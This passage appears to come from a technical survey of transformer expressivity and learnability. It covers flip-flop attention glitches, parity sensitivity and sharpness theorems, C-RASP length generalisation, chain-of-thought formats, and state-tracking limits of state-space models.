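Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, tested transformers on a task that requires copying a single stored bit but no counting. Each string is a series of instructions, each followed by a bit. The instruction `w` writes its bit to memory, `i` marks its bit to be ignored, and `r` reads the memory. The network only has to predict the bit after each `r`. In `w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0`, the last bit must be 0 because the most recent write stored a 0.

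A two-layer transformer can represent this task for any string. One head has to find the most recent `w` and copy the bit that follows it. The task also matters in practice because memory cells like this one are among the building blocks of the shortcuts described earlier for finite automata.

The training strings had 512 symbols, and 80% of their instructions were `i`. The test strings were the same length, but 98% of the instructions were `i` in the "sparse" set and 10% in the "dense" set. Long gaps between a write and a later read are rare in the training data but common in the sparse set. For a read late in a string, the chance that the last write lies more than 100 instructions back is about 1 in 38,000 in the training data and 37% in the sparse set.

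The baseline transformer had six layers and 19 million parameters. It appeared to learn the task perfectly when tested on new strings like those it was trained on, but it made occasional errors on both the sparse and the dense strings. The error rate varied greatly between random seeds and even during a single training run. A one-layer LSTM given a twentieth as much training made no errors in any of 100 runs.

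Liu and colleagues then tried to remove the errors, training 10,625 transformers in all. More data from the same mix, longer training and larger networks helped somewhat. Adding a penalty for spreading attention over many positions cut errors about tenfold. Training on a mixture that included sparse and dense strings helped far more than anything else, but they still found errors in 19 of 25 runs.

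They discuss two possible causes. The first is the dilution of soft attention described by Hahn, in which the correct position gets too small a share of the weight in a long string. Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because errors also occurred on dense strings, where the last write is usually very close. The second possible cause is that a head can concentrate on the wrong position. They prove that in a simplified one-layer model, even a sharply focused head may attend to the wrong write unless its weights satisfy an exact condition. They found such heads in networks trained with the penalty, including one that attended to an early write instead of the most recent one.

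Liu and colleagues named these errors "attention glitches" and suggested that similar ones cause some of the false statements language models make about text in their input. They did not test this hypothesis, and they say a test would be difficult because nobody has the necessary control over a language model's training data.

### Composition and arithmetic

Yuan and colleagues report that accuracy falls as problems require more steps. They cite *Faith and Fate* (2023) by Dziri and colleagues, a study of multiplication, logic puzzles and dynamic programming (solving a large problem by combining the answers to smaller ones). Yuan and colleagues link such failures to models matching new problems to similar ones in their training data instead of carrying out a procedure.

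Training experiments on arithmetic support the same conclusion. According to Yuan and colleagues, Lee and colleagues (2023) varied how they selected examples, wrote the sums and optimised the models, but their transformers still did not generalise to problems with more steps. Hu and colleagues (2024) found that errors were concentrated around carries and concluded that transformers solve new sums by comparing them with sums from training.

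Multiplication is in TC0, so the circuit bound doesn't explain why transformers fail at it. Yuan and colleagues offer another mathematical explanation, in which errors compound. If each step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and can magnify earlier errors by a factor $L$ greater than 1, the total error after $k$ steps is at most about $L^k \varepsilon$. With $L = 2$ and $k = 10$, that is $1{,}024\varepsilon$. This fits the observed failures, but it is only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that they are unavoidable. A network can also stop small errors from growing by rounding each intermediate result to the nearest valid value, as the extra layers in Brösamle and Eckstein's construction do.

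The length of training also affects whether a network generalises. Some networks begin to generalise only long after they have fitted their training examples, which is known as grokking. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) concerns two-step reasoning without a chain of thought after such prolonged training. If a network with two or more layers fails at two-step reasoning after ordinary training, the one-layer bound of Peng and colleagues does not explain the failure, and longer training is worth trying.

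### Which algorithm a trained model uses

Error rates alone don't show how a network gets its answers. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined the internal computations of transformers trained on the cup problem with three and five cups. Most of their experiments started from Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter language model already trained on general text. They generated a million sequences of 100 moves and trained on 90% of them, giving the model the correct row after every move.

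They compared the networks with four possible algorithms. The first applies one move per layer. The second uses a constant-depth shortcut, which exists for three cups. The third combines moves in pairs, as the logarithmic-depth constructions do, so the length covered doubles at each layer. The fourth works out whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which halves the number of possible rows, and then finds the exact row by combining moves in pairs.

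To tell these apart, Li and colleagues overwrote parts of the network's internal state:

1. They took two sequences that differed only in the first move and therefore ended in different rows.
2. They ran the network on the second sequence, but at one layer they replaced the vectors at the first $t$ positions with those from the first sequence.
3. They checked whether the answer changed to the final row of the first sequence.

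If it did, those $t$ positions still held the information about the first move that the network was going to use. With eight moves, the doubling algorithm puts this information at position 1 before the first layer, and at positions 2, 4 and 8 after the first, second and third layers. The replaced section must therefore double in length with each layer to include it. If the network applied one move per layer, the section would only have to grow by one position per layer.

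The trained networks matched the doubling pattern, with or without the even-or-odd step. Li and colleagues supported this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read the current row from a network's internal vectors. The longest sequence for which the probes could read the correct row grew roughly exponentially with depth. In networks that used the even-or-odd step, some early heads attended mainly to moves made up of an odd number of swaps. Li and colleagues caution that a network using a given algorithm must show that algorithm's patterns, but that finding them doesn't prove the network uses exactly that algorithm.

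They found no network that used the constant-depth shortcut for three cups. Tracking three cups is in TC0 and tracking five probably is not, but training led to the same two algorithms for both. Training therefore may not find a constant-depth solution even when one exists.

All the networks were accurate up to about the 100 moves used in training, and then accuracy fell sharply. The networks that used plain doubling generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the others. In the others, the even-or-odd part stayed correct on longer sequences than the full row did. If every layer doubled the length covered, the 12 layers of Pythia-160M would be enough for 4,096 moves, so the ideal algorithm would not run out of layers near 100 moves. But Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments showed that trained networks are less efficient than this ideal.

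The algorithm a network learned depended on details of its training, and changing only the order of the training examples could switch it. About half of the GPT-2 models learned each algorithm. Pythia models tended towards plain doubling if they had first been trained on text and towards the even-or-odd version if not. Model size made little difference. Training a network first to predict whether the number of swaps was even or odd led it to learn the even-or-odd version, which usually generalises worse.

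### Failed tasks and proven limits

The table compares the failures with the limits on a single forward pass. In the last column, "no" means that no theorem rules out the task for transformers of this general kind.

| Task and study | Model | Trained on | Tested on | Result | Does a proven limit exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| parity, Bhattamishra and colleagues | up to 4 layers, width up to 32 | 2–50 bits | 52–100 bits | 0.0% of strings entirely right | no |
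| brackets with a reset, Bhattamishra and colleagues | 1 layer, no position vectors | shorter strings | longer strings | 38.9% of strings entirely right | yes |
| parity, Delétang and colleagues | 5 layers, width 64 | 1–40 symbols | 41–500 symbols | 52.0% (chance 50%) | no |
| writing a string twice, Delétang and colleagues | 5 layers, width 64 | 1–40 symbols | 41–500 symbols | 52.8% (chance 50%) | no |
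| arithmetic with brackets, Delétang and colleagues | 5 layers, width 64 | 1–40 symbols | 41–500 symbols | 32.5% (chance 20%) | yes, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| remembering one bit, Liu and colleagues | 6 layers, 19 million parameters | 512 symbols | 512 symbols, different mix | occasional errors | no |
| three cups, Li and colleagues | mostly 160 million parameters | up to 100 moves | longer sequences | sharp drop soon after the training length | no |
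| five cups, Li and colleagues | mostly 160 million parameters | up to 100 moves | longer sequences | sharp drop soon after the training length | yes, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |

A theorem fully accounts for the failure only for the brackets with a reset. The two strings that a single layer can't tell apart have only five symbols, so the limit applies at the lengths tested. For arithmetic with brackets and for five cups, the bound doesn't give the length at which a network of a given size must fail.

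Even where the table has a "no", the exact network in the experiment may have been unable to do the task. The known constructions for parity use position vectors that contain $i/n$ or grow with the length of the string, and neither Bhattamishra and colleagues nor Delétang and colleagues tried these. The parity failures could therefore come from the training procedure, the position vectors, or both.

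Formal results can still help predict what models will learn in training. In his thesis, Bhattamishra compares transformers with recurrent networks on tasks such as looking up the symbol at a given position, where one architecture provably needs a much larger network than the other. In his experiments, the architecture that could represent a task with a smaller network generally learned it better.

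## Proofs about which solutions training finds

The hand-built networks prove that some weights compute parity, yet many of the training runs in the previous section ended at weights that don't. To explain this gap, some theorists study how the weights that solve a task are spread among all possible weights. Others replace training with an idealised procedure that is easier to analyse. A few have simplified the network enough to analyse gradient descent itself, the usual training method, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error.

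### Why parity solutions are fragile

Hahn and Rofin start from average sensitivity, the measure that Kozachinskiy and colleagues later used to show that one layer can't compute parity. If $f$ answers 1 or −1, and $x^{\oplus i}$ is the string $x$ with bit $i$ flipped, then

$$\mathrm{as}_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{x} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tfrac14 \big|f(x) - f(x^{\oplus i})\big|^2$$

A flip that changes the answer adds 1 to the inner sum, and any other flip adds 0. The average is $n$ for parity and 1 for the task of reporting the first bit, where only flipping that bit changes the answer. Majority is in between, because a flip can change the answer only when the numbers of ones and zeros are nearly equal. Of the 32 strings of five bits, 20 have two or three ones, and in each of these, three of the five possible flips change the majority. The average is 60/32, or about 1.9. For longer strings it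 is roughly $0.8\sqrt{n}$.

Soft attention reduces the effect of a single bit to about $1/n$, so a network that computes parity has to amplify tiny differences. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides a vector by the spread of its entries, and the result is large if the entries are almost equal. Hahn and Rofin take the largest such factor in each layer, multiply the factors together and call the product the blowup. They prove that

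$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Blowup}(x)^2\big] \ \ge\ \frac{\mathrm{as}_n(f)}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n}$$

where $H$ is the number of heads and $C$ grows with the size of the weights and position vectors. For parity, the right side keeps growing with $n$, so longer strings require larger weights or more amplification. For majority and the first bit it stays bounded.

Amplification makes a network fragile. Suppose a network encodes its answer in a tiny number $s$, which is 0.001 for odd strings and −0.001 for even ones, and stores it as the vector $(s, -s)$. Normalisation with $\epsilon = 0$ turns this into $(1, -1)$ for odd strings and $(-1, 1)$ for even ones. If a small change in the weights adds 0.01 to the first entry, the two vectors become $(0.011, -0.001)$ and $(0.009, 0.001)$. Normalisation turns both into $(1, -1)$, so the network answers "odd" to every string. On longer strings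 $s$ is smaller, so a smaller change is enough to cause this error.

The sharpness theorem makes this general. Hahn and Rofin measure sharpness as the average squared change in the output when the weights $\theta$ move a distance $\rho$ in a random direction:

$$S_{\rho,n}(T_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\| = \rho}\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x)\big)^2$$

For a transformer with $L$ layers whose answers are exactly 1 or −1, and whose vectors have width $d > 12L$, they prove that

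$$\lim_{\rho \to 0}\ \liminf_{n \to \infty}\ S_{\rho,n}(T_\theta) \ \ge\ \liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{\mathrm{as}_n(T_\theta)}{n} - L\,e^{-\Omega(d)}$$

The last term is negligible for wide networks. For parity, this makes the right side almost 1, which is the squared error of a network that always outputs 0, halfway between the two answers. For majority and the first bit, $\mathrm{as}_n/n$ goes to zero and the theorem gives no useful bound. The random change in the weights, however small, makes a parity network fail on long enough strings, but a small enough change may do no harm on strings of one fixed length. Training would therefore have to find an exact parity solution to get one that works at every length. Chiang and Cholak had noticed this problem for one weight of their own network, and the theorem extends it to every transformer it covers.

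Hahn and Rofin's result covers networks with unlimited precision and with $\epsilon = 0$. But it requires $C$ to stay bounded, which excludes the four-layer parity network described earlier, because that network's position vectors grow with the length of the string. The result is also restricted to encoders, and Hahn and Rofin point out that it describes the loss landscape, not the path training takes through it.

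The researchers trained encoders on one string length at a time, from 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each task and length. They discarded the runs that did not converge, then measured sharpness by adding random noise to the weights of the others. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with length. For majority, the first bit, and the mean of the bits, sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. In 39 successful runs on parity with 25 bits, sharpness jumped when the error fell to zero.

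Another experiment trained networks on random yes-or-no functions of ten bits, using 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. Across all 1,024 strings, the functions the networks learned were less sensitive than the true ones. This fits the theory, since less sensitive functions have flatter solutions, but the experiment tested only inputs of the same length as the training data.

A chain of thought removes the difficulty with parity. If the model writes out the running parity after each bit, each step has a sensitivity of 2, however long the string is. In Hahn and Rofin's tests with such a chain, sharpness stayed low even for strings of around 300 bits. Circuit complexity does not explain the improvement, because parity is in TC0 and a single pass can compute it without the chain.

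### From an average to a full profile

The first-bit task has an average sensitivity of only 1, so Hahn and Rofin's theorem doesn't predict any difficulty with it. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) reach a different result in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* by counting how many strings have each level of sensitivity. They call these counts the sensitivity profile and concentrate on strings with sensitivity 0, where no single bit flip changes the answer.

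Their main theorem concerns a transformer with $L$ layers, width $D$ and $\epsilon = 0$, whose weights are drawn at random from a bounded region. With probability 1, for every sufficiently large $N$, the network has at least

$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L} - 5}$$

strings of length $N$ with sensitivity 0. The proof begins with the same amplification. A large blowup requires some vector to have almost no spread, and only a small volume of weights produces such a vector. For most weights, then, flipping a bit changes the output too little to move it across a fixed margin of confidence.

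Any task with fewer such strings occupies a set of weights with volume zero:

| Task | Average sensitivity | Strings with sensitivity 0 | Isolated, by Hahn and Rofin's theorem? | Volume zero, by Kövér and colleagues' theorem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parity | $n$ | none | yes | yes |
| first bit | 1 | none | not shown | yes |
| majority | about $0.8\sqrt{n}$ | most | not shown | not shown |

Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the set of weights that compute majority has positive volume. The limit is stricter if $\epsilon$ is positive, as in real implementations. A transformer with bounded weights and a fixed margin can then recognise a language on arbitrarily long strings only if, for long enough strings, the answer depends only on length.

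They describe the first-bit task as provably unlearnable, but their own experiments show that transformers learn it reliably at moderate lengths. The two don't conflict because the proof applies only to "sufficiently large" lengths. With 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, the size of the smallest GPT-2, the exponent in the formula is about 27. At $N = 200$ the formula then gives more strings than the $2^{200}$ that exist, so "sufficiently large" must mean more than 200 bits and may mean far more.

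The theorem also concerns random weights, whereas training adjusts the weights to fit the data. If points lie exactly on a line, a random draw will almost never hit the correct slope, but gradient descent gets as close to it as needed. Kövér and colleagues connect the theorem to training through earlier results that link the volume of weights consistent with a task to how well a random network that fits the training data will generalise. They acknowledge that training is not the same as sampling such a network. In their experiments, the bias towards low sensitivity persisted after training, and networks trained on parity did not reach the right profile.

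### Programs that predict length generalization

Sensitivity explains why parity is difficult, but it gives no general test for which tasks a transformer will still do correctly on longer inputs. In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou and colleagues proposed one based on RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and feed-forward parts can compute. They defined a restricted version, RASP-L, and conjectured that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on a task if a short RASP-L program solves it at every length. They suggested that parity may have no such program. Hahn and Rofin observe, however, that the expressive power of RASP-L is not well understood, which makes the conjecture hard to apply to a new task.

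Yang and Chiang (2024) introduced a more precisely defined language called C-RASP. Its programs can test which symbol is at a position, count the positions so far that meet a condition, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine true-or-false values. This program computes majority:

```
ones(i)     := #[j ≤ i] Q1(j)
zeros(i)    := #[j ≤ i] Q0(j)
majority(i) := zeros(i) + 1 ≤ ones(i)
```

`Q1(j)` is true if symbol $j$ is a 1, and `#[j ≤ i]` counts the positions up to $i$ where the condition holds. The string 1101 has three ones and one zero, so the last line is true at its final position. An extended version adds tests for nearby positions, such as the position just before, and for patterns that repeat with position.

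No C-RASP program can copy an arbitrary string. Once a program has read its input, its later steps depend on the input only through a fixed number of counts and a few recent symbols. With ten counts and an input of 1,000 bits, each count takes about 10 bits, so the program carries forward roughly 100 bits, which is not enough to reproduce the input. No C-RASP program can compute parity in a single pass either, because C-RASP can compare two counts but can't check whether a count is odd.

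In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025), Huang, Yang and colleagues connected these programs to learning. Their idealised learner chooses only among transformers in which the interaction between two positions depends on their distance and vanishes beyond some distance. For each training length $n$, it picks one that is right on every input of up to $n$ symbols, with a penalty that favours simple transformers. If the task has a C-RASP program, then once the training length exceeds some $N_0$, the chosen transformer is also right on longer inputs.

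*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments mostly agree with this prediction. Transformers tend to generalise on tasks with a program and to fail on longer inputs when researchers have shown no program exists.

### A ceiling for chains with a fixed vocabulary

Kraus and colleagues apply the framework to chains of thought. Chains of thought can solve problems outside TC0 if someone chooses the weights, and the researchers want to find out whether this is still true of chains that the idealised learner can extend to new lengths. In their version, a C-RASP program has one rule for each possible next token, and exactly one rule must apply at every step.

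The format of the chain matters even for parity. For 0010100, the usual chain of running parities is E E O O E E E, with E for even and O for odd. To write the fifth token, the model has to find the fifth bit, and C-RASP cannot look up an arbitrary position by its number. Kraus and colleagues instead use the chain E O E, which starts with E and adds a token only when the parity changes. A C-RASP program can write this chain by counting. It alternates between E and O until it has written one more token than there are ones in the input, then repeats the last token as its answer.

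But for problems outside TC0, no rewording of the chain helps as long as the vocabulary is fixed. Kraus and colleagues prove that if a C-RASP program can decide a language with a chain of thought, then the language is in TC0, however long the chain is. The proof uses the same observation about counts:

1. A threshold circuit reads the input and computes every count in the program at the last few positions.
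2. These numbers determine every token the program will write from then on, including the answer.
3. There are only polynomially many combinations of counts, so the circuit can store the final answer for each one in a table.

With ten counts at a single position and an input of 1,000 bits, the table needs about $10^{30}$ entries. That is far fewer than the $10^{301}$ possible inputs, and the number of entries grows only polynomially with input length. The circuit looks up where the chain would end instead of carrying it out.

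The idealised learner must therefore sometimes fail to generalise on any problem outside TC0. For the cups, this depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. More precisely, for some function $f$, the learner fails for infinitely many training lengths $n$ when tested on lengths up to $f(n)$. The proof doesn't limit how fast $f$ grows, so it leaves open whether a model trained on 30 swaps can handle 60. The learner is defined for transformers with no position vectors or with ordinary absolute ones. Kraus and colleagues expect the same failure with the rotary and ALiBi encodings common in language models, because other work has shown that C-RASP can express transformers that use them.

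### Signposts and logged changes

To simulate a Turing machine, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction searches the chain of thought for the most recent visit to the current tape cell. The task of remembering one bit, on which trained transformers made occasional errors, uses the same operation. C-RASP can't express this operation in general.

Kraus and colleagues replace the search by changing the text in two ways. First, they give every cell a unique "signpost" token, which follows the cell's symbol in the input and appears again whenever the chain mentions the cell. The number of signposts grows with the size of the problem, but C\*-RASP, an extended language that Sarrof and colleagues introduced in 2026, can test whether two signposts match without a separate rule for each one.

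Second, the chain records changes instead of values. Suppose a cell starts with 0, then changes from 0 to 1, from 1 to x, and from x back to 1. To find the current symbol, the program counts the changes into and out of each symbol:

| Symbol | At the start | Changes into it | Changes out of it | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Exactly one symbol has a balance of 1, and that symbol is in the cell now. The order of the changes doesn't matter, so the program no longer has to find the last one.

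Each step of the machine takes four tokens: the machine's state, the signpost of the current cell, a separator and the change. A run of $N$ steps on one tape takes $4N$ tokens, plus the output. With these two devices, Kraus and colleagues prove that C\*-RASP programs with a chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, and that Sarrof and colleagues' idealised learner can generalise such chains to longer problems.

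Real models have a fixed vocabulary, but their context window is also fixed, and Kraus and colleagues calculate that half as many signposts as the window has positions would be enough. The later signposts must also appear in training, so each training example starts its numbering at a random point.

Jiang and colleagues (2026) had already obtained chains that generalise in length and can run any computation, but they used specially designed position encodings and simulated counter machines, which can take many more steps than a Turing machine. Hou and colleagues (2025) pursued a similar goal with a chain format called Turing Programs, which makes copying easier by forbidding repeated sequences of tokens. Because of this restriction, the format can't run some Turing machines.

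### Testing the formats

To test the theory, Kraus and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 25 million parameters, six layers and eight heads on problems up to length 30, then tested them on problems up to length 60. Models trained on problems up to length 50 produced similar curves. All tasks used a chain of thought, and only its format varied.

On parity, the usual chain failed on longer strings, while the chain that records changes worked well up to twice the training length.

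The second task was to evaluate a formula made of AND, OR, NOT and truth values. The plain chain lists the value of each part of the formula. In the signpost version, each part has a number, and the prompt lists each operator with the numbers of the parts it combines. Generalization improved markedly with the signpost version. Part of the improvement may come from an easier problem, because the numbers also follow the order in which the model should evaluate the parts, so the prompt already contains the structure that a model with the plain format has to work out.

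The third was a version of the cup problem with five objects and a list of swaps. When the swaps were numbered as signposts, models generalised to about 1.7 times the training length, or roughly 51 swaps, and also recording changes improved the results. In a simpler variant with only two kinds of object, models with signposts alone had trouble updating the state in long problems, and recording changes solved this. This result supports the prediction that signposts and recorded changes remove different obstacles.

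The results describe good runs rather than typical ones. For each format, Kraus and colleagues trained seven random seeds with each of three configurations and reported the three seeds that did best on a validation set that included lengths beyond the training range.

They also tried the formats on Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral Small (24 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion), all released in 2024 or early 2025. Each prompt contained five worked examples, with ordinary numbers as signposts. They tested 100 problems at each of five lengths from 10 to 30. Signposts generally improved accuracy on formulas and on the five-object task, and the gains grew with length. Without signposts, models sometimes did worse than random guessing on long problems because they stopped following the instructions.

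In a third test, the models had to give the final values of variables in code without any intermediate reasoning. They did much better when a comment on each line gave the old and new value, as in `node_b: 1 -> 0`. In all these tests, the format changes based on the theory helped without retraining, even though the models were far larger than those in the first experiment, at least at these lengths.

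### What gradient descent provably finds

Idealised learners leave out the search for good weights. Proofs about gradient descent include it, but so far only for very simple networks.

Kim and Suzuki studied a harder version of parity in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024), in which only $k$ of the $n$ bits count and the learner doesn't know which. Huang, Zhu and colleagues restate the two main results in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026). A method limited to polynomially many examples and slightly inaccurate gradients can't do noticeably better than guessing when the training data contain only final answers, but a one-layer transformer can learn the task efficiently when the data also contain the intermediate results.

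The intermediate results form a tree. The first ones are the parities of pairs of relevant bits, the next ones combine two of those, and so on up to the answer. Suppose 16 of 32 bits are relevant. A learner trained only on answers has to find the right set of bits among about 601 million, and a guess that misses even one relevant bit matches the right answer only half the time. If the learner is also trained on the intermediate results, it only has to find the two earlier positions that each result depends on. The last result has the most candidates, 1,035 pairs, and the training signal for each pair is separate.

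The impossibility result depends on keeping secret which bits count. In ordinary parity every bit counts, so there is no unknown set to search for. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why transformers fail at ordinary parity, and sensitivity is a better explanation.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues also prove that the network can learn to work without the chain. Training starts with the full tree and then replaces one level at a time with blanks, so that each layer of the network learns to compute one level. For $k = 16$ this takes four stages and four layers. The trained network then gives the answer in a single pass. Training on answers alone would not have found this function, although the same network could already represent it, so the intermediate results mattered because they led training to the right weights.

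The proof greatly simplifies the network. Attention depends only on positions, the feed-forward part is a fixed function that already multiplies two bits, and each position can attend only to levels of the tree below its own. Each training stage is one gradient step, after which the weights are rounded to whole numbers. Much of the solution is therefore built in, and training only has to determine which positions belong together.

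In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) analysed state tracking, which goes beyond TC0, in a one-layer transformer without position vectors. The prompt defines each named variable by applying an action to another variable, and the model writes out the variables' values one by one. To write the next value, it has to attend to the last value it wrote and to the clause with the next action.

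They prove that gradient descent learns this for short problems, and that how far the model generalises depends on the type of action. It generalises further when exactly one action leads from any state to any other. Examples are turning a dial with six positions and rearranging a whole row of five cups. In such cases, attention concentrates sharply on the two relevant clauses, and a model trained on problems of constant length can solve problems of length $d^{c}$, where $d$ is the maximum length in the setting and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

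Following a single cup is the unfavourable type of task. If a cup moves from position 1 to position 3, any of 24 rearrangements could have moved it. Irrelevant clauses then take some of the attention, and the model generalises only to a constant multiple of its training length. In experiments, models trained on the dial were almost perfect on much longer problems, while those trained on the five-position task did poorly.

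Self-training overcomes this limit. At each stage the model solves problems twice as long as those it was trained on, then trains on its own solutions. Huang, Wen and colleagues prove that about $\log d$ stages are enough to reach length $d$, and in their experiments the length the model could solve also grew steadily. The proof relies on the model being accurate at the doubled length, since otherwise it would train on its own mistakes.

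Following a single cup is NC1-complete, so if TC0 and NC1 differ, as is usually conjectured, gradient descent has learned something outside TC0 and generalized it to longer problems. The vocabulary explains why this doesn't contradict the upper limit of Kraus and colleagues. Each step in these problems has its own variable name, so longer problems need more names, and the model can use the names to locate the steps.

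A further obstacle applies both when a model answers directly and when it writes a chain of thought whose steps aren't supervised in training. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), Abbe and colleagues define the globality degree of a task as the smallest number of tokens that together reveal a useful amount of information about the answer, given how often each symbol occurs. One of their examples is a graph that forms either one ring of $2m$ points or two rings of $m$ points each. The edges are listed in random order, and fewer than $m$ of them aren't enough to tell the two cases apart. They argue, using experiments and proofs under additional assumptions, that transformers can't efficiently learn tasks with a high globality degree. They call this the globality barrier.

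The globality barrier arises because gradient descent improves a network gradually. If no small group of tokens is informative, early changes to the weights bring no measurable benefit. The parity of a secret half of the bits has high globality, while the parity of the whole string has none because the number of ones gives the answer, so globality and sensitivity explain different failures.

Giving a model room for intermediate tokens doesn't overcome the barrier if training leaves their content open. Teaching it a specific chain of steps does, provided each step depends on only a few tokens, but Abbe and colleagues found that such chains don't always work on longer problems. An "inductive" scratchpad, in which each new state depends only on the question and the previous state, worked better. On some arithmetic tasks, models trained with it generalised to problems up to six times as long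 as those in training.

### How far an idealised learner represents gradient descent

The learner behind C-RASP differs from real training in ways that make its guarantees optimistic. It fits every input up to the training length, whereas real training sees only a sample of them. There are more than two billion bit strings of up to 30 bits. The learner also never settles on a poor solution. Kraus and colleagues found that standard training on the five-object task could do so, because many easy tokens outweighed the few decisive ones. To prevent this, they weighted errors on signposts and comparison symbols seven times as heavily as other errors. The guarantee also holds only beyond an unspecified length $N_0$, so it doesn't predict that training to length 30 is enough for any particular task. Kraus and colleagues regard it as an open question how gradient descent can achieve this kind of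 generalization reliably.

The negative results apply even less directly to trained models. Even if the idealised learner fails at some length, gradient descent might still find weights that work at every length anyone tests, because the results don't specify where failure begins. The experiments support the framework mainly as a guide to which formats will do better. They don't test the negative results themselves, because no experiment can check every length.

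*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) treats the ceiling of Kraus and colleagues as a fact about real training. Structural generalization here means applying a finite set of grammatical rules correctly to every new combination of them, at any depth. Sentences built from "both … and", "either … or" and "it is not the case that" can express any Boolean formula, so working out whether they are true is NC1-hard. Wei combines this with the ceiling and concludes that pure transformers can't learn structural generalization if TC0 and NC1 differ.

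The first step is sound, but the conclusion holds only for the idealised learner, with a fixed vocabulary and sentences of unlimited depth. In the same paper, Kraus and colleagues prove that a growing vocabulary removes the ceiling, and their models generalised better on Boolean formulas once the parts had names. Wei also uses the argument to explain scores on SLOG, a benchmark of unfamiliar sentence structures, where transformers reach 40.6% on the relevant categories and systems with built-in grammatical rules reach 70.8%. But SLOG tests nesting only to depth 12, and some fixed-depth transformer can evaluate every sentence up to that depth. The ceiling does not imply that training must fail to find it.

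## Comparing architectures that have different formal limits

If a formal limit causes models to fail in practice, an architecture without that limit should do better with the same data and training. Researchers have mostly tested this with recurrent networks. LSTMs learned parity where many transformers failed. But an LSTM applies a non-linear function at every step, so the steps must run one at a time, which makes training on long texts slow.

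Linear recurrent networks avoid the problem with a simpler update:

$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the input at position $i$, $h_i$ is the state, and the matrices $A_i$ and $B_i$ may depend on the input. A computer can multiply the matrices in pairs, just as the circuit for the cups combined rearrangements in pairs, so it needs only about $\log n$ rounds. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba belong to this family.

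### Recurrent models with the transformer's limit

S4 and Mamba look better suited to state tracking than transformers because they carry a state. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill and colleagues proved that they nonetheless lie inside TC0. Written out in full, the state is

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} \big(A_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\big) B_j x_j$$

A threshold circuit can add $n$ terms in constant depth, so only the matrix products could require more depth. In S4, every step uses the same matrix, so each product is a power of that matrix. Mamba's matrices depend on the input but are diagonal, so each step multiplies each entry of the state by one number. Constant-depth threshold circuits can compute both kinds of product if precision grows with $\log n$.

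The proof no longer applies if the matrices depend on the input and are not diagonal. $A_i$ can then be the 5×5 matrix that rearranges five entries the way move $i$ rearranges the cups. Multiplying these matrices solves the S5 word problem.

Merrill and colleagues tested three problems with 60 elements each, so that only the structure differed. The first was the hard version of the cup problem, limited to 60 rearrangements. The second used a solvable group in which order mattered, and the third was addition modulo 60. As the theory predicts, S4, Mamba and transformers with a fixed number of layers did not learn the cup problem, while a simple non-linear recurrent network and a linear one with input-dependent matrices each learned it with one layer. But transformers and state-space models also did worse than recurrent networks on easier problems, which the TC0 bound does not rule out, so the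 bound can't explain the whole gap.

### Negative eigenvalues

Mamba also fails at parity, which is inside TC0. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, extended earlier work that traced this failure to the signs of the eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line. If the state is a single number, so is the matrix, which is then its own eigenvalue. Mamba's eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1.

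Suppose the input consists entirely of ones and each step changes the state $h$ to $0.9h + 1$. The state goes through 1, 1.9 and 2.71 and approaches 10. At finite precision it eventually stops changing, although the parity keeps alternating. Grazzi and colleagues' theorem generalises this to matrices. A linear recurrent network with finite precision and finitely many layers can compute parity at every length only if some layer's matrix has an eigenvalue that is negative or not real.

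Parity is easy with a factor of −1. The network changes $h$ to $1 - h$ when it reads a 1 and keeps $h$ when it reads a 0. If the state starts at 0, it goes through 1, 0, 0, 1 as the network reads 1101.

Grazzi and colleagues therefore changed the range of eigenvalues from $[0, 1]$ to $[-1, 1]$, which adds no computational cost. In Mamba, they replaced each diagonal entry $s$ with $2s - 1$. DeltaNet, another linear recurrent network, uses the matrix $I - \beta kk^\top$, where $k$ is a vector of length 1 and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. They replaced $\beta$ with $2\beta$. For $\beta = 1$ and $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt2$, the old and new matrices are

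$$I - kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

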